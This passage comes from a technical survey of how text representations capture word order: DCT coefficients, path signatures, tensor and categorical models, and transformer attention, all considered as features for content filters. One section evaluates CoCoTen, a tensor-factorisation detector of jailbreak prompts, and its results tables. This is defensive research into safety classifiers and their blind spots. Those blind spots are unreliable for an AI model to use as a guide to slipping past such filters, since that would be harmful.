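|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF of words | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| TF-IDF with bigrams | 63.8% | 55.7% |
| Averaged vector | 50.2% | 52.0% |
| DCT, two coefficients | 52.3% | 70.4% |
| DCT, seven coefficients | 62.6% | 70.6% |
| Best trained network | 83.6% | 76.2% |
| People | 98% | 85% |

The comparison is rough because Conneau and colleagues used naive Bayes for the TF-IDF rows and small neural networks for the other representations. Even so, bigrams detect local changes but barely detect exchanged clauses, while the second DCT coefficient does the opposite.

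In a sentence of 20 words, exchanging the first and last words moves c[1] by 0.63 times the distance between their vectors, while exchanging the two middle words moves it by only 0.05 times the distance between theirs. The weights for higher coefficients vary faster along the sentence, so those coefficients pick up smaller rearrangements.

The extra coefficients helped less on practical tasks. Accuracy in sorting questions by type rose from 83.2% with a plain average to 89.8% with three coefficients. On film reviews, the average scored 78.3% and the DCT versions between 77.4 and 78.5%. Adding coefficients also made it harder to recover a sentence's words from its vector. When a classifier had to identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contained, accuracy fell from 91.1% with the first coefficient alone to 79.8% with seven. Extra coefficients could therefore make a filter that relies mainly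 on vocabulary less accurate overall.

### Path signatures

A path signature is a list of numbers that describes the shape of a path. Singh and Agarwal (2026), in *Iterated Integrals as Lexical Fingerprints*, turn a sentence into a path by joining its word vectors in order with straight lines. The signature's first level, called depth one, is the last word's vector minus the first word's. For "dog bites man" it is man − dog, or (−1, 1), whatever the verb. Reversing the sentence reverses the sign of depth one, as it does for the second DCT coefficient of a three-word sentence.

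Depth two multiplies movements that follow one another. Formally, it is an iterated integral, an integral over all pairs of moments in which one comes before the other. For a path made of straight lines, the integral reduces to a sum. With "bites" as (0.5, 0.8), the path moves by (−0.5, 0.8) from "dog" to "bites" and by (−0.5, 0.2) from "bites" to "man". The term S(1, 2) multiplies each movement in the first number by the later movements in the second, and counts movements within the same step by half:

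S(1, 2) = (−0.5)(0.2) + ½ [(−0.5)(0.8) + (−0.5)(0.2)] = −0.35

S(2, 1) = (0.8)(−0.5) + ½ [(0.8)(−0.5) + (0.2)(−0.5)] = −0.65

Half the difference, ½ (−0.35 + 0.65) = 0.15, is the signed area between the path and the straight line from "dog" to "man". Reversing the path flips the sign, so "man bites dog" has an area of −0.15.

Depth two contains products, so even a linear score on it can represent interactions between words, including words at opposite ends of a sentence. The tensor models of meaning also rely on products of vectors. The signature grows quickly with depth, however. With d numbers per word, depth two adds d² numbers and depth three adds d³. For d = 50, the signature has 2,550 numbers up to depth two and 127,550 up to depth three. Singh and Agarwal ran out of memory at depth three with longer word vectors.

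Signatures also lose information that an average keeps. They depend only on movement, so every one-word text has the same signature, and "a very very good dog" has the same signature as "a very good dog". A filter would probably need to use a signature alongside the average.

For pairs of sentences, Singh and Agarwal correlated the distance between the two representations with several measures of how much the texts differ. With 50 numbers per word, the correlation with the number of character edits was 0.04 for averages, 0.37 for depth one and 0.35 for depth two. For the share of words in common, it was 0.66, 0.35 and 0.69. They explain the correlations with character edits by how edits change the path. That can't fully explain the result at depth one, which ignores every word between the first and the last.

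To test word order, they randomly shuffled sentences and compared how much each shuffle changed the order with the distance between the signatures before and after. Averages did not change, as the algebra requires. They report a positive correlation for signatures but no coefficient, so the relationship could be weak or strong. They did not test signatures in a classifier.

### Which methods have tests on safety data

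Only the n-gram methods add word order to an average. Anthropic's fastText classifier for pretraining data used bigrams, and so did the word-based filters that Majhi, Górski, Schwarz, and Lee and Kondor tested with their colleagues. The reported scores are for words and bigrams together, so we can't tell from them how much the bigrams added. A more informative test would compare the same filter with and without bigrams on pairs of texts that contain the same words in a different order.

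| Method | Order-aware? | Range of order | Size of the text's vector | Tests on safety or spam data | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector | No | None | d | Yes, as fastText without n-grams in some filters | Strong on topics, 50% on reversed pairs |
| Word bigrams | Yes | Two neighbouring words | One number per bigram, or ten in all with fastText | Yes, together with single words | 0.3 to 4.4 points over fastText without bigrams |
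| Character n-grams | Yes | A few characters, up to eight in the suffix tree | One number per run | Yes, on spam, harmful Polish text and matched requests | Tolerate altered spelling |
| DCT, K coefficients | Yes | Whole sentence, coarsely | K × d | None | 70% on exchanged clauses |
| Path signature, depth two | Yes | Whole sentence | d + d² | None | Positive correlation with shuffling, size not reported |

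## Tensor models of meaning and tensor methods for detection

The depth-two terms of a path signature can represent interactions because they multiply numbers from different parts of a sentence. Tensor models of meaning use the same idea more directly. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices, so a vector is a tensor with one index and a matrix is a tensor with two.

Researchers use tensors on text for two different purposes, composition and factorisation. Composition multiplies the vectors of words to get a representation of a phrase or sentence. Factorisation stacks data about many texts into one array and approximates the array by a few simple patterns. Composition can distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", but its published tests are small and mostly measure similarity of meaning. Factorisation did well at detecting jailbreak prompts when very few of them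 were labelled, though that result provides little evidence about word order.

### The tensor product

The tensor product of two vectors, written v ⊗ w, contains every product of a number from v with a number from w. If v has n numbers and w has m, the tensor product has nm numbers, which can be arranged in a matrix with the product of the i-th number of v and the j-th number of w in row i, column j. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) gives the general definition.

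With "dog" as (1, 0) and "man" as (0, 1), and each inner bracket giving one row,

dog ⊗ man = [[0, 1], [0, 0]]

man ⊗ dog = [[0, 0], [1, 0]]

The two orders fill different cells, whereas the sum of the two vectors is (1, 1) either way.

How far apart the two matrices are depends on the words. Widdows, Kitto and Cohen (2021), in *Quantum Mathematics in Artificial Intelligence*, give a useful rule for the dot product of two tensor products, which is the product of the dot products of the words in matching positions:

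(a ⊗ b) · (c ⊗ d) = (a · c)(b · d)

For vectors of length 1, the cosine between dog ⊗ man and man ⊗ dog is the square of the cosine between "dog" and "man". If two nouns have a cosine of 0.2, their tensor products in the two orders have a cosine of 0.04, so swapping the nouns changes the representation almost completely. For nouns with a cosine of 0.9, the result is 0.81. The tensor product is therefore least sensitive to swaps of similar nouns, as in "Petrarch meets Laura", where readers also find it hard to guess the roles from the words alone.

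The rule also allows two phrases to be compared without building either tensor. Widdows and colleagues describe a 2007 proposal by Clark and Pulman to represent a whole sentence as the tensor product of its words, such as dog ⊗ bites ⊗ man. However, only sentences with the same structure can be compared this way. "Dog bites man" becomes a tensor with three indices and "dog sleeps" becomes a tensor with two, so the dot product between them is undefined.

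### Binding words to roles

Another approach multiplies each word by a vector for its role in the sentence and adds up the results. Smolensky (1987), in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems*, calls the words fillers. Let the role of biter be (1, 0) and the role of bitten be (0, 1). The two headlines become

dog ⊗ biter + man ⊗ bitten = [[1, 0], [0, 1]]

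man ⊗ biter + dog ⊗ bitten = [[0, 1], [1, 0]]

The first column contains the biter's vector and the second column the victim's. Multiplying the second matrix by the biter's role vector gives (0, 1), which is "man". Smolensky shows that such a representation returns every filler exactly if the structure does not exceed its capacity, and degrades gradually beyond that. With 300 numbers per word and 10 per role, the representation has 3,000 numbers regardless of sentence length.

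Roles can be assigned by meaning instead of position. "Man bitten by dog" gets the same matrix as "dog bites man" if the program that assigns the roles labels the dog as the biter. The second DCT coefficient cannot do this because it depends only on where the words appear. But the method requires such a program, and if the program assigns the wrong roles, the filter scores the wrong event.

Role binding makes a representation sensitive to word order, but a linear score on it still has no interactions. The score adds a fixed amount for "dog" as biter and a fixed amount for "man" as bitten, whatever else the sentence contains. Suppose the newspaper wants every headline about a dog biting a person or a person biting a dog, but none about dogs biting dogs or people biting people. No choice of fixed amounts separates these two groups, for the same reason that no additive score could handle picnics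 in snow and skiing in heatwaves.

### Why products can represent interactions

The newspaper's rule becomes easy if the filter multiplies the two nouns by each other instead of by roles. Biter ⊗ bitten has one cell for every combination:

| Headline | Filled cell | Weight of that cell | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog bites dog | Row 1, column 1 | 0 | No |
| Dog bites man | Row 1, column 2 | 1 | Yes |
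| Man bites dog | Row 2, column 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Man bites man | Row 2, column 2 | 0 | No |

A linear score on the product is the sum over i and j of Wᵢⱼ aᵢ bⱼ, where a and b are the vectors for the biter and the victim, and W is the table of weights. Replacing "dog" with "man" as the biter raises the score by 1 when the victim is a dog and lowers it by 1 when the victim is a man. The effect of one word therefore depends on the other, an interaction that role binding lacked.

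The tensor product alone leaves out the separate effects of the words. Appending a constant 1 to each vector before multiplying fixes this. The tensor product of (1, a) and (1, b) contains 1, a, b and ab, so one linear score can use both the individual words and their combination. An interaction among three words requires a product of three vectors.

### Letting the grammar decide what to multiply

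If a sentence is represented as the tensor product of all its words, sentences with different structures have tensors of different shapes. *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning* (Coecke, Sadrzadeh and Clark, 2010) avoids this by letting grammar determine how the words' tensors combine. The model is usually called the categorical model, after category theory, which it uses to connect grammar with word meaning.

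The grammatical half is a pregroup grammar, a system that Joachim Lambek developed, in which every word has a type and neighbouring types can cancel. A noun has type n and a complete statement has type s. A transitive verb has type nʳ s nˡ, which means that it produces a statement once it has a noun on its left and a noun on its right. "John likes Mary" has the types

n (nʳ s nˡ) n

1. The type of "John" cancels with nʳ.
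2. The type of "Mary" cancels with nˡ.
3. Only s remains, so the sentence is grammatical.

"Man dog bites" has the types n n (nʳ s nˡ). "Dog" cancels with nʳ, but nothing follows the verb to cancel nˡ, so the words do not form a statement.

The other half attaches numbers to the types. A noun is a vector, and a transitive verb is a tensor with three indices, for the subject, the sentence and the object. Each cancellation becomes a contraction, which multiplies matching numbers along a shared index and adds up the results. The k-th number of the sentence's vector is

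sₖ = the sum over i and j of subjectᵢ × verbᵢₖⱼ × objectⱼ

Every grammatical statement ends up as a vector in the same space, so "dog bites man" and "dog sleeps" are now comparable.

In the simplest case, the sentence's vector is a single number and the verb is an ordinary matrix. Let "bites" be

[[0, 0.9], [0.1, 0]]

with rows for the subject and columns for the object. For "dog bites man", the subject (1, 0) selects the first row, (0, 0.9), and the dot product with the object (0, 1) is 0.9. For "man bites dog", the subject selects the second row, (0.1, 0), and the dot product with "dog" is 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 separates the headlines. If the phrase "is bitten by" has the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged, "man is bitten by dog" also scores 0.9.

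Coecke and colleagues point out that if the numbers can only be 0 and 1, the model reduces to classical logic, in which a sentence is true or false. They also give types to "does" and "not", so that the same procedure applies to "John does not like Mary". With one number for true and one for false, for instance, "not" could be a matrix that swaps them, whereas an average can only add the vector for "not" to the rest.

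The categorical model's reliance on grammar is also a weakness in a content filter. A filter that averages word vectors can score any string of words. The categorical model produces a vector in the sentence space only for a complete grammatical statement, so an operator needs a separate rule for fragments, typing errors and scrambled text. For example, splitting "dog bites man" after "bites" leaves "dog bites", which lacks an object, and "man", a lone noun, and neither has a vector in the sentence space. The operator also needs a rule for combining several sentences. If the filter averages their vectors, a linear score on that average can represent interactions within sentences but not between them.

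### The size of a verb

If noun and sentence vectors each have 300 numbers, an adjective, which turns one noun vector into another, needs 300², or 90,000, numbers. A transitive verb needs 300³, or 27 million, and a verb with two objects, like "gives", needs 300⁴, or 8.1 billion. At four bytes per number, a thousand transitive verbs would occupy 108 gigabytes, and the training text would need enough examples of each verb to determine its 27 million numbers.

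Taking the tensor product of all the word vectors in a sentence, as the 2007 proposal does, takes far more space. Each additional word multiplies the size by 300, so a ten-word sentence would need about 6 × 10²⁴ numbers. In *Domain and Function*, Turney (2013) treats this exponential growth as a basic objection to tensor products, though he notes that a tensor made from one product of vectors can be stored as those vectors.

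One way to avoid the growth is circular convolution, which adds up the cells of a tensor product in groups until the result is as short as a word vector again. For two numbers per word it gives

(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)

Circular convolution gives the same result when a and b are exchanged, so by itself it does not record word order. To record order, a model has to treat the first and second words differently before convolving them. Turney adds that the compression loses information and that circular convolution did poorly in an earlier comparison by Mitchell and Lapata.

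The more common shortcut is to give each verb a matrix instead of a three-index tensor. Milajevs, Kartsaklis and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating Neural Word Representations in Tensor-Based Compositional Settings*, describe several versions. In the relational version, a program finds every occurrence of the verb in a large collection of text and adds up the products subject ⊗ object. If "bites" occurs nine times with a dog as subject and a man as object, and once the other way round, the sum is

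9 (dog ⊗ man) + 1 (man ⊗ dog) = [[0, 9], [1, 0]]

Dividing by ten gives the matrix in the example above. When the matrix comes from unlabelled text, the scores of 0.9 and 0.1 therefore measure how usual the event is, which is the same information that lets people guess who bit whom from a shuffled clause. A filter for harmful content needs a different quantity, so it would have to learn the matrix, or at least the weights applied to its output, from labelled examples.

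### Evidence from verbs and short sentences

Coecke and colleagues presented the mathematics of their model and left its implementation to later work. According to Widdows and colleagues, Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh implemented the model in 2011. Its similarity scores for subject-verb-object sentences correlated with human ratings at 0.21, compared with 0.17 for multiplying the word vectors element by element, which ignores word order.

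In a broader comparison, Milajevs and colleagues tested seven tensor-based methods, along with addition and element-by-element multiplication, on three sets of word vectors. Two sets came from counts of neighbouring words, one in the British National Corpus (BNC) and one in the web collection ukWaC. The third came from word2vec, a neural network.

Their first task concerned ambiguous verbs, such as "meets" in "system meets specification", which is closer in meaning to "satisfies" than to "visits". Each method computed a vector for the original sentence and another for the same sentence with one of these verbs substituted. Its score was the correlation between the cosine of the two vectors and human ratings. The second task was to predict how similar people find two subject-verb-object sentences.

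| Method | Verb sense: BNC | ukWaC | word2vec | Sentence similarity: BNC | ukWaC | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb alone | 0.212 | 0.325 | 0.107 | 0.491 | 0.602 | 0.561 |
| Addition | 0.103 | 0.275 | 0.149 | 0.682 | 0.732 | 0.689 |
| Multiplication | 0.348 | 0.041 | 0.095 | 0.597 | 0.321 | 0.341 |
| Relational tensor | 0.285 | 0.341 | 0.362 | 0.558 | 0.437 | 0.618 |
| Copy-object tensor | 0.334 | 0.331 | 0.456 | 0.571 | 0.306 | 0.655 |

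The copy-object method multiplies the verb's matrix by the object's vector, then multiplies the result element by element with the subject's vector. It scored highest on verb sense, with 0.456 using word2vec, compared with 0.149 for addition. On sentence similarity, however, addition beat all seven tensor methods on every set of vectors. With the ukWaC vectors, even the verb alone beat all seven.

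The success on verb sense is evidence for interactions between words, since the right sense of "meets" depends on its subject and object. It is weak evidence about word order, because each comparison keeps the subject and object in place and changes only the verb. Multiplication, which ignores word order, was the best method on the BNC vectors.

Milajevs and colleagues also tested the word vectors on detecting paraphrases and on classifying utterances in telephone conversations by what the speaker is doing, such as asking a question. For these tasks, they combined the vectors only by addition and multiplication, because tensor models could efficiently handle only sentences of fixed structure. Most text that a content filter processes has no fixed structure.

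### Tests with reversed phrases

Turney tested word order directly. In one experiment, a model had to choose which of seven words matched a two-word phrase, such as "kennel" for "dog house". He then made the test harder by adding a reversed version of each choice, for fourteen in all. The model now had to pick both the right word and the right order, choosing "dog house means kennel" over "house dog means kennel".

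In a second experiment, models rated the similarity of two phrases, such as "large number" and "great majority". Turney added a copy of each pair with the second phrase reversed, as in "large number" and "majority great", and gave all the copies the lowest possible rating.

| Model | Matching a word, original | With reversals | Rating phrases, original | With reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turney's dual-space model | 58.3% | 41.5% | 0.48 | 0.55 |
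| Multiplication | 57.5% | 27.4% | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Addition | 50.1% | 22.5% | 0.51 | 0.22 |

Addition and multiplication lost about half of their correct answers on the first test, as one would expect, because the right answer now always ties with its own reversal. On the second test, addition went from slightly ahead of the dual-space model to far behind it, although only the test had changed.

The second test probably overstates the difference. No one rated the reversed pairs, and Turney acknowledges that some of the ratings he assigned them are open to dispute. Readers tend to mentally correct "rate interest" to "interest rate", so they might rate it as similar to "tax charge". On phrases made of two nouns, where a reversal more often makes sense, the dual-space model's correlation fell from 0.54 to 0.37, still higher than addition's 0.25.

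The dual-space model gives each word two vectors, one for its subject area and one for its function. "Dog" and "kennel" share a subject area, while "house" and "kennel" share a function. To rate the similarity of two phrases, the model compares their first words and their second words in both spaces, multiplies the four similarities and takes the fourth root, without building a vector for either phrase. This method is closely related to the tensor product because, by the rule for dot products given above, multiplying the similarities of words in matching positions gives the similarity of the phrases' tensor products. The experiment therefore suggests that comparing words position by position detects reversals without storing a tensor.

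Turney also cites Thomas Landauer's estimate that 80% of the meaning of English text comes from word choice and 20% from word order, which fits the good results of addition on ordinary tests.

### A recent model that follows the parse tree

In *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour*, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2026) keep the idea that grammar should guide composition but replace the word tensors with a neural network. A parser first divides the sentence into phrases, and the phrases into smaller phrases and words. The network then combines two neighbouring parts at a time, from the words up to the whole sentence. A second, smaller network tracks each phrase's grammatical category and adjusts the first network, so that it can combine the parts of a noun phrase differently from those of a verb phrase.

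The network uses one set of weights for the whole language. With 300-dimensional GloVe vectors as input, the part that combines meanings has 3.7 million weights, less than a seventh of the number the full categorical model uses for a single transitive verb. The network learned from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, mainly by reconstructing the words of each phrase from its vector.

Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher tested the result on tasks from Conneau and colleagues, including detecting exchanged clauses and identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contains. They compared each version of their model with an average of the same word vectors.

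| Source of the word vectors | Exchanged clauses: average | Tree model | Word content: average | Tree model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 54.7% | 69.0% | 86.7% | 44.4% |
| RoBERTa | 73.2% | 73.9% | 62.6% | 40.9% |
| Llama | 74.9% | 72.0% | 55.6% | 25.4% |

The tree model added a lot of information about order to GloVe, whose vectors ignore context. It added almost nothing to the vectors from RoBERTa and Llama, two transformers whose vectors already depend on the surrounding words. DCT embeddings, which don't need a parser, did about as well on exchanged clauses as the GloVe version of the tree model. The tree model did better than the averages at predicting grammatical properties, such as the sequence of the sentence's main phrases, where accuracy with GloVe rose from 65.5% to 87.6%.

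Losing word content would matter to a filter that relies on vocabulary. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher treat the word content task as an outlier, partly because recent language models also do badly on it, and exclude it from their overall averages.

They also left out the test with swapped neighbouring words, because half of its sentences are not fluent and the model needs a valid parse. The categorical model has the same difficulty with "man dog bites". Both methods work best on well-formed sentences, but the text a filter receives may not be well formed.

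### Tensors on quantum computers

Quantum mechanics combines separate systems with the tensor product, which is why some researchers hope to run compositional models on quantum hardware. The state of one quantum bit, or qubit, is a vector of two numbers. The joint state of q qubits has 2^q numbers, so 25 qubits are enough to represent the 27 million numbers of a transitive verb. A program cannot read those numbers directly, because each measurement returns only one outcome, so estimating a score takes many repetitions.

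In 2021, Widdows and colleagues wrote that many of the practical steps were at an early stage, although researchers had already carried out some of them on physical machines. They described exponential savings in memory as a promise. Such savings would ease the problem of size but would not remove the need for a parser or labelled examples.

The experiments with compositional tensors described here measured similarity, word sense and grammatical information. None of them tested a tensor as a safety filter or used text written to mislead a classifier.

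### Factorising word pairs to find jailbreaks

Tensor factorisation starts from data about many texts and looks for patterns they share. Kadali and Papalexakis (2025), in *CoCoTen*, use it to detect jailbreak prompts when few labelled examples are available. Their method has four steps:

1. **Count word pairs.** For each prompt, make a matrix with a row and a column for every word in the whole collection. Each cell records how often two words occur within a few words of each other in that prompt. The main results use a window of five.
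2. **Stack the matrices.** With N different words and M prompts, the stack is an N × N × M tensor.
3. **Factorise the tensor.** Approximate each prompt's matrix as a weighted sum of R patterns that all the prompts share. The main results use ten patterns.
4. **Classify by neighbours.** Represent each prompt by its ten weights, and label an unknown prompt according to the labelled prompts whose weights are closest.

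The third step is the CP decomposition, a standard way to break a tensor into simple parts. For prompt k it gives

matrix of prompt k ≈ cₖ₁ (a₁ ⊗ b₁) + cₖ₂ (a₂ ⊗ b₂) + … + cₖᵣ (aᵣ ⊗ bᵣ)

where r is the number of patterns. The vectors a and b are the same for all prompts, and only the weights c differ. Suppose one pattern pairs "dog" with "bites" and another pairs "picnic" with "thunderstorm". A headline about a dog bite would then have weights near (1, 0), and a calendar entry about a wet picnic would have weights near (0, 1).

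Almost all of the tensor's cells are empty. With 10,000 words and 2,000 prompts, it has 200 billion cells, or 100 million for each prompt, and a 100-word prompt fills at most about a thousand of them. Factorising the tensor reduces each prompt to ten numbers, using patterns found in both labelled and unlabelled prompts.

### Whether the counts record word order

A program can count word pairs symmetrically or directionally. For the pair "dog" and "bites", a symmetric count adds 1 to two cells, one in the "dog" row and "bites" column and the other in the "bites" row and "dog" column. A directional count adds 1 only to the cell whose row belongs to the earlier word. Kadali and Papalexakis describe counting pairs of terms within a window but do not specify which kind of count they use.

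If the count is symmetric, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have identical matrices, because all three words fall within one window, and no later step can tell them apart. Reversing the word order of any text also leaves its matrix unchanged. A directional count would distinguish the two sentences, because reversing a text would then swap the rows and columns of its matrix.

Even a symmetric count depends on word order in longer texts, because moving a word can put it outside another word's window. For example, "a dog that was hungry bit a man that was asleep" has the same bigram counts as the version with "dog" and "man" exchanged. With a window of five, however, "man" and "asleep" form a pair only in the first sentence, and "dog" and "asleep" only in the second. The counts therefore show who was asleep, but not who bit whom, because both nouns are within the window of "bit" in both sentences.

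As with bigrams, splitting a text removes the pairs that cross the cut. Two parts of a prompt that are further apart than the window form no pairs with each other, so the matrix is the sum of their separate contributions. The nearest-neighbour step is non-linear, so its result may still depend on the combination.

### Results with few labels

Kadali and Papalexakis compared CoCoTen with an SVM and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, both using TF-IDF features. They used four collections of jailbreak and harmless prompts and varied the share of labeled prompts from 20% down to 0.5%. They also report F1 scores for BERT but don't break them down by the share of labeled prompts.

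| Collection | CoCoTen, 20% | SVM, 20% | Random forest, 20% | CoCoTen, 0.5% | SVM, 0.5% | Random forest, 0.5% | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak Classification | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| Jailbreak LLMs | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Combined collection | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.76 |

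With 20% of the labels, the random forest was slightly better than CoCoTen on two collections and clearly better on the other two. With 0.5%, CoCoTen was much better on all four. The F1 of 0.83 that Kadali and Papalexakis highlight comes from the combined collection, where 0.5% of the labels is about 13 prompts. The results varied considerably between data splits, with standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.19.

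If F1 is averaged over the two classes, a program that gives every prompt the same answer scores about 0.33 on balanced data. The baseline SVM scored 0.32 to 0.34, so it had probably put nearly every prompt in one class. A badly placed threshold can cause this even when the features contain useful information, and AUROC would have shown whether it did. The lead also shrank quickly as labels were added. With 2% of the labels, the random forest was ahead by 0.71 to 0.69 on Jailbreak LLMs and by 0.77 to 0.70 on WildJailbreak.

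CoCoTen also had the advantage of drawing its patterns from labelled and unlabelled prompts together, whereas the SVM and the random forest learned only from the labelled ones. A fairer baseline would factorise ordinary word counts from all the prompts and apply the same nearest-neighbour step. Comparing CoCoTen with that baseline would show how much the word pairs contribute.

The collections also differ in difficulty. The combined collection takes its jailbreaks from one source and its harmless prompts from another, so a classifier may succeed by recognising the source. Kadali and Papalexakis attribute the lower scores on Jailbreak LLMs to repeated prompts and those on WildJailbreak to prompts that a language model generated. BERT also did worse on these two collections, which suggests that the data are part of the reason.

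CoCoTen took 18 to 48 seconds to run at all the label shares, compared with 58 to 112 seconds for the random forest and 98 to 2,826 seconds for the SVM. BERT took 975 to 1,598 seconds for a single pass. The SVM's times reflect the particular program more than TF-IDF, since Górski and colleagues' word-based classifier trains in seconds.

These times are for a fixed collection, but a filter in front of a chat model receives prompts one at a time. It would have to keep the patterns a and b fixed and find the ten weights that best fit each new matrix, or repeat the factorisation. With fixed patterns, a pair containing a word absent from the original collection has no cell in the tensor, so new words would be as much of a problem as they are for TF-IDF. Kadali and Papalexakis leave integration into a live system to future work.

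CP decomposition can also be applied to a language model's activations instead of word counts. The activations form an array with one index for the prompt, one for the token's position and one for the place in the activation vector. Factorising that array would again give each prompt a short list of weights. Those weights could depend on word order, because the activations do. But a factorisation keeps only the strongest shared patterns, so it might discard the difference between two orderings along with the noise.

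## How much transformer representations respond to word order

Current transformers can all give "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" different activations. The size of the difference has to be measured, and it depends on how the words are reordered. Randomly shuffling a sentence's words changes the representations of recent models considerably. Swapping who does what to whom seems to change them much less, though even a small change may be enough for a classifier trained on such pairs to tell them apart.

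### Where a transformer gets word order

The layers of a transformer mix information between tokens by self-attention. In a simplified version, the new vector of token i is a weighted mean of the vectors of all n tokens:

yᵢ = aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢₙxₙ

The weight aᵢⱼ is exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) divided by its sum over all tokens j, so that the weights add up to 1. Real layers first multiply the vectors by learned matrices, but these are the same for every position, so they don't affect the argument.

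Let "dog" be (1, 0), "man" (0, 1) and "bites" (0.5, 0.8). "Dog" has a dot product of 1 with itself, 0.5 with "bites" and 0 with "man", which gives weights of 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186 and a new vector of (0.66, 0.43). None of these numbers depends on word order, so "dog" gets the same new vector in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". Reordering the inputs only reorders the outputs, so the mean of the three outputs is (0.49, 0.62) for both headlines. The rest of the layer processes each token separately, so reordering has the same effect after any number of layers.

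A transformer like this ignores word order once its outputs are averaged. It can still represent interactions between words, because the weight between two words depends on both. It could handle the calendar rule about picnics and thunderstorms but not the newspaper's rule about bites.

Position information lets a transformer represent the same words differently when their order changes. BERT adds a position vector to each word's vector, so "dog" enters the network as dog + p₁ in first place and as dog + p₃ in third place. The mean of the inputs is still (dog + bites + man + p₁ + p₂ + p₃) / 3 for both "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". The means differ only after an attention layer, where dog + p₁ and dog + p₃ have different dot products with the other tokens. Many newer models instead adjust the attention weights by the relative position of two tokens. This adjustment has to depend on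 which token comes first, because if it used only the distance between them, a text and its reversal would again have the same mean.

One-way attention also makes representations depend on word order, even without position vectors. In models that generate text, such as Llama, each token can use only itself and the tokens before it. *ReverseEOL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a weakness for text representations, since early tokens lack the context that follows them. But it also means that "dog" stays at (1, 0) in "dog bites man", where nothing comes before it, and becomes (0.66, 0.43) in "man bites dog". The two headlines now have different means, (0.69, 0.41) and (0.31, 0.78).

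A probe on the last token would need two such layers to tell the headlines apart. Suppose both headlines end with the same full stop. After one layer, the full stop's vector is a weighted mean over the same words, so it is the same in both. It differs only after the second layer, because by then the vectors of the earlier words differ.

A model with access to word order may not use it, just as a guard model may not apply a rule it receives.

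### Random shuffling and role reversal

Researchers change word order in two main ways. Random shuffling might turn "the president advised the doctor" into "doctor the advised president the", which is ungrammatical. Role reversal swaps the two nouns to produce "the doctor advised the president", which is grammatical but has a different meaning.

A representation that recorded only which words occur and whether the text is fluent would change a lot when the words were shuffled, but it would be the same for the two sentences about the president and the doctor. Sensitivity to shuffling is therefore weak evidence that a filter can detect who did what to whom.

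A role reversal can also change whether a filter should flag a text. But if a text should be flagged, a shuffled version of it may well need flagging too, since people can usually work out who did what from the words alone.

### BERT on shuffled text

Hessel and Schofield (2021), in *How effective is BERT without word ordering?*, fine-tuned BERT on text shuffled into a new random order in every pass through the data, and also tested it on shuffled text. The last column of the table gives their figures for a simpler baseline, averaged GloVe vectors.

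| Task | BERT, normal text | BERT, shuffled text | Averaged GloVe vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI: does this sentence answer the question? | 90.6 | 86.2 | 72.1 |
| SST-2: is this film review positive? | 92.6 | 86.7 | 80.0 |
| CoLA: is this sentence grammatical? | 50.7 | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| Is this social media post offensive? | 84.1 | 83.4 | 77.0 |

The first two rows are accuracies and the last is an F1 score. The CoLA row is a correlation multiplied by 100, so guessing would score about 0. CoLA, which tests sentence structure, was the only task where the score collapsed without word order. On offensiveness, the task closest to content filtering, BERT lost less than a point.

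BERT kept most of its lead over averaged vectors after shuffling, including 14 of 18.5 points on QNLI. Much of its advantage on such tasks must therefore come from something other than word order, such as interactions between words or better representations of word meaning. On longer texts, BERT had no lead. In a test on classifying medical transcripts with a mean length of 578 tokens, averaged fastText vectors were 39.4% accurate, shuffled BERT 34.3% and normal BERT 30.1%.

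Like the shuffled LSTM of Shen and colleagues, Hessel and Schofield's experiment measures how much a task requires word order, not how a BERT trained on normal text would react to shuffled text. They also removed capitals and punctuation, so the performance losses slightly overstate the role of order. BERT may also partly reconstruct the likely order from the words.

The losses were much larger on some constructions. On a diagnostic set of difficult sentences, BERT's score for double negation ("I have never seen a hummingbird not flying") fell from 31.7 to −4.3, on a scale where guessing scores 0. For quantifiers, as in "all of the victims" against "some of the victims", it fell from 61.8 to 46.1.

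They also examined BERT's word vectors before any fine-tuning. They took 800 sentences, put each into up to 32 random orders, and tried to match every word in the shuffled version with its counterpart in the original by comparing vectors. The matching worked far better than chance in every layer, but less well in later layers. So a word's vector depends more on word order in later layers, but still largely reflects which word it is.

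### Sentence pairs with the same words

Shuffling words reveals little about how representations respond to role reversal. To test that, researchers needed fluent sentences that share their words but differ in meaning. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built *PAWS*, a dataset of 108,463 sentence pairs with high word overlap. They made the difficult pairs by swapping words in a controlled way and by translating sentences into another language and back. Human raters then judged whether the sentences were fluent and whether each pair were paraphrases. For example, "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" are not paraphrases.

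*On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers* (2021) points out that paraphrase and non-paraphrase pairs in PAWS both have high word overlap, so counting shared words should not be enough to tell them apart.

The best models of the time, trained on existing paraphrase data, were less than 40% accurate on PAWS. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) reports that BERT was 91.3% accurate on ordinary pairs of questions from the site Quora and 32.2% accurate on 677 PAWS pairs made from such questions. An accuracy that far below 50% suggests that BERT had learned a rule that works on ordinary questions and fails on PAWS. In the ordinary data, two questions that share most of their words are usually paraphrases, but a model that labels every such pair a paraphrase will get most of the swapped pairs wrong.

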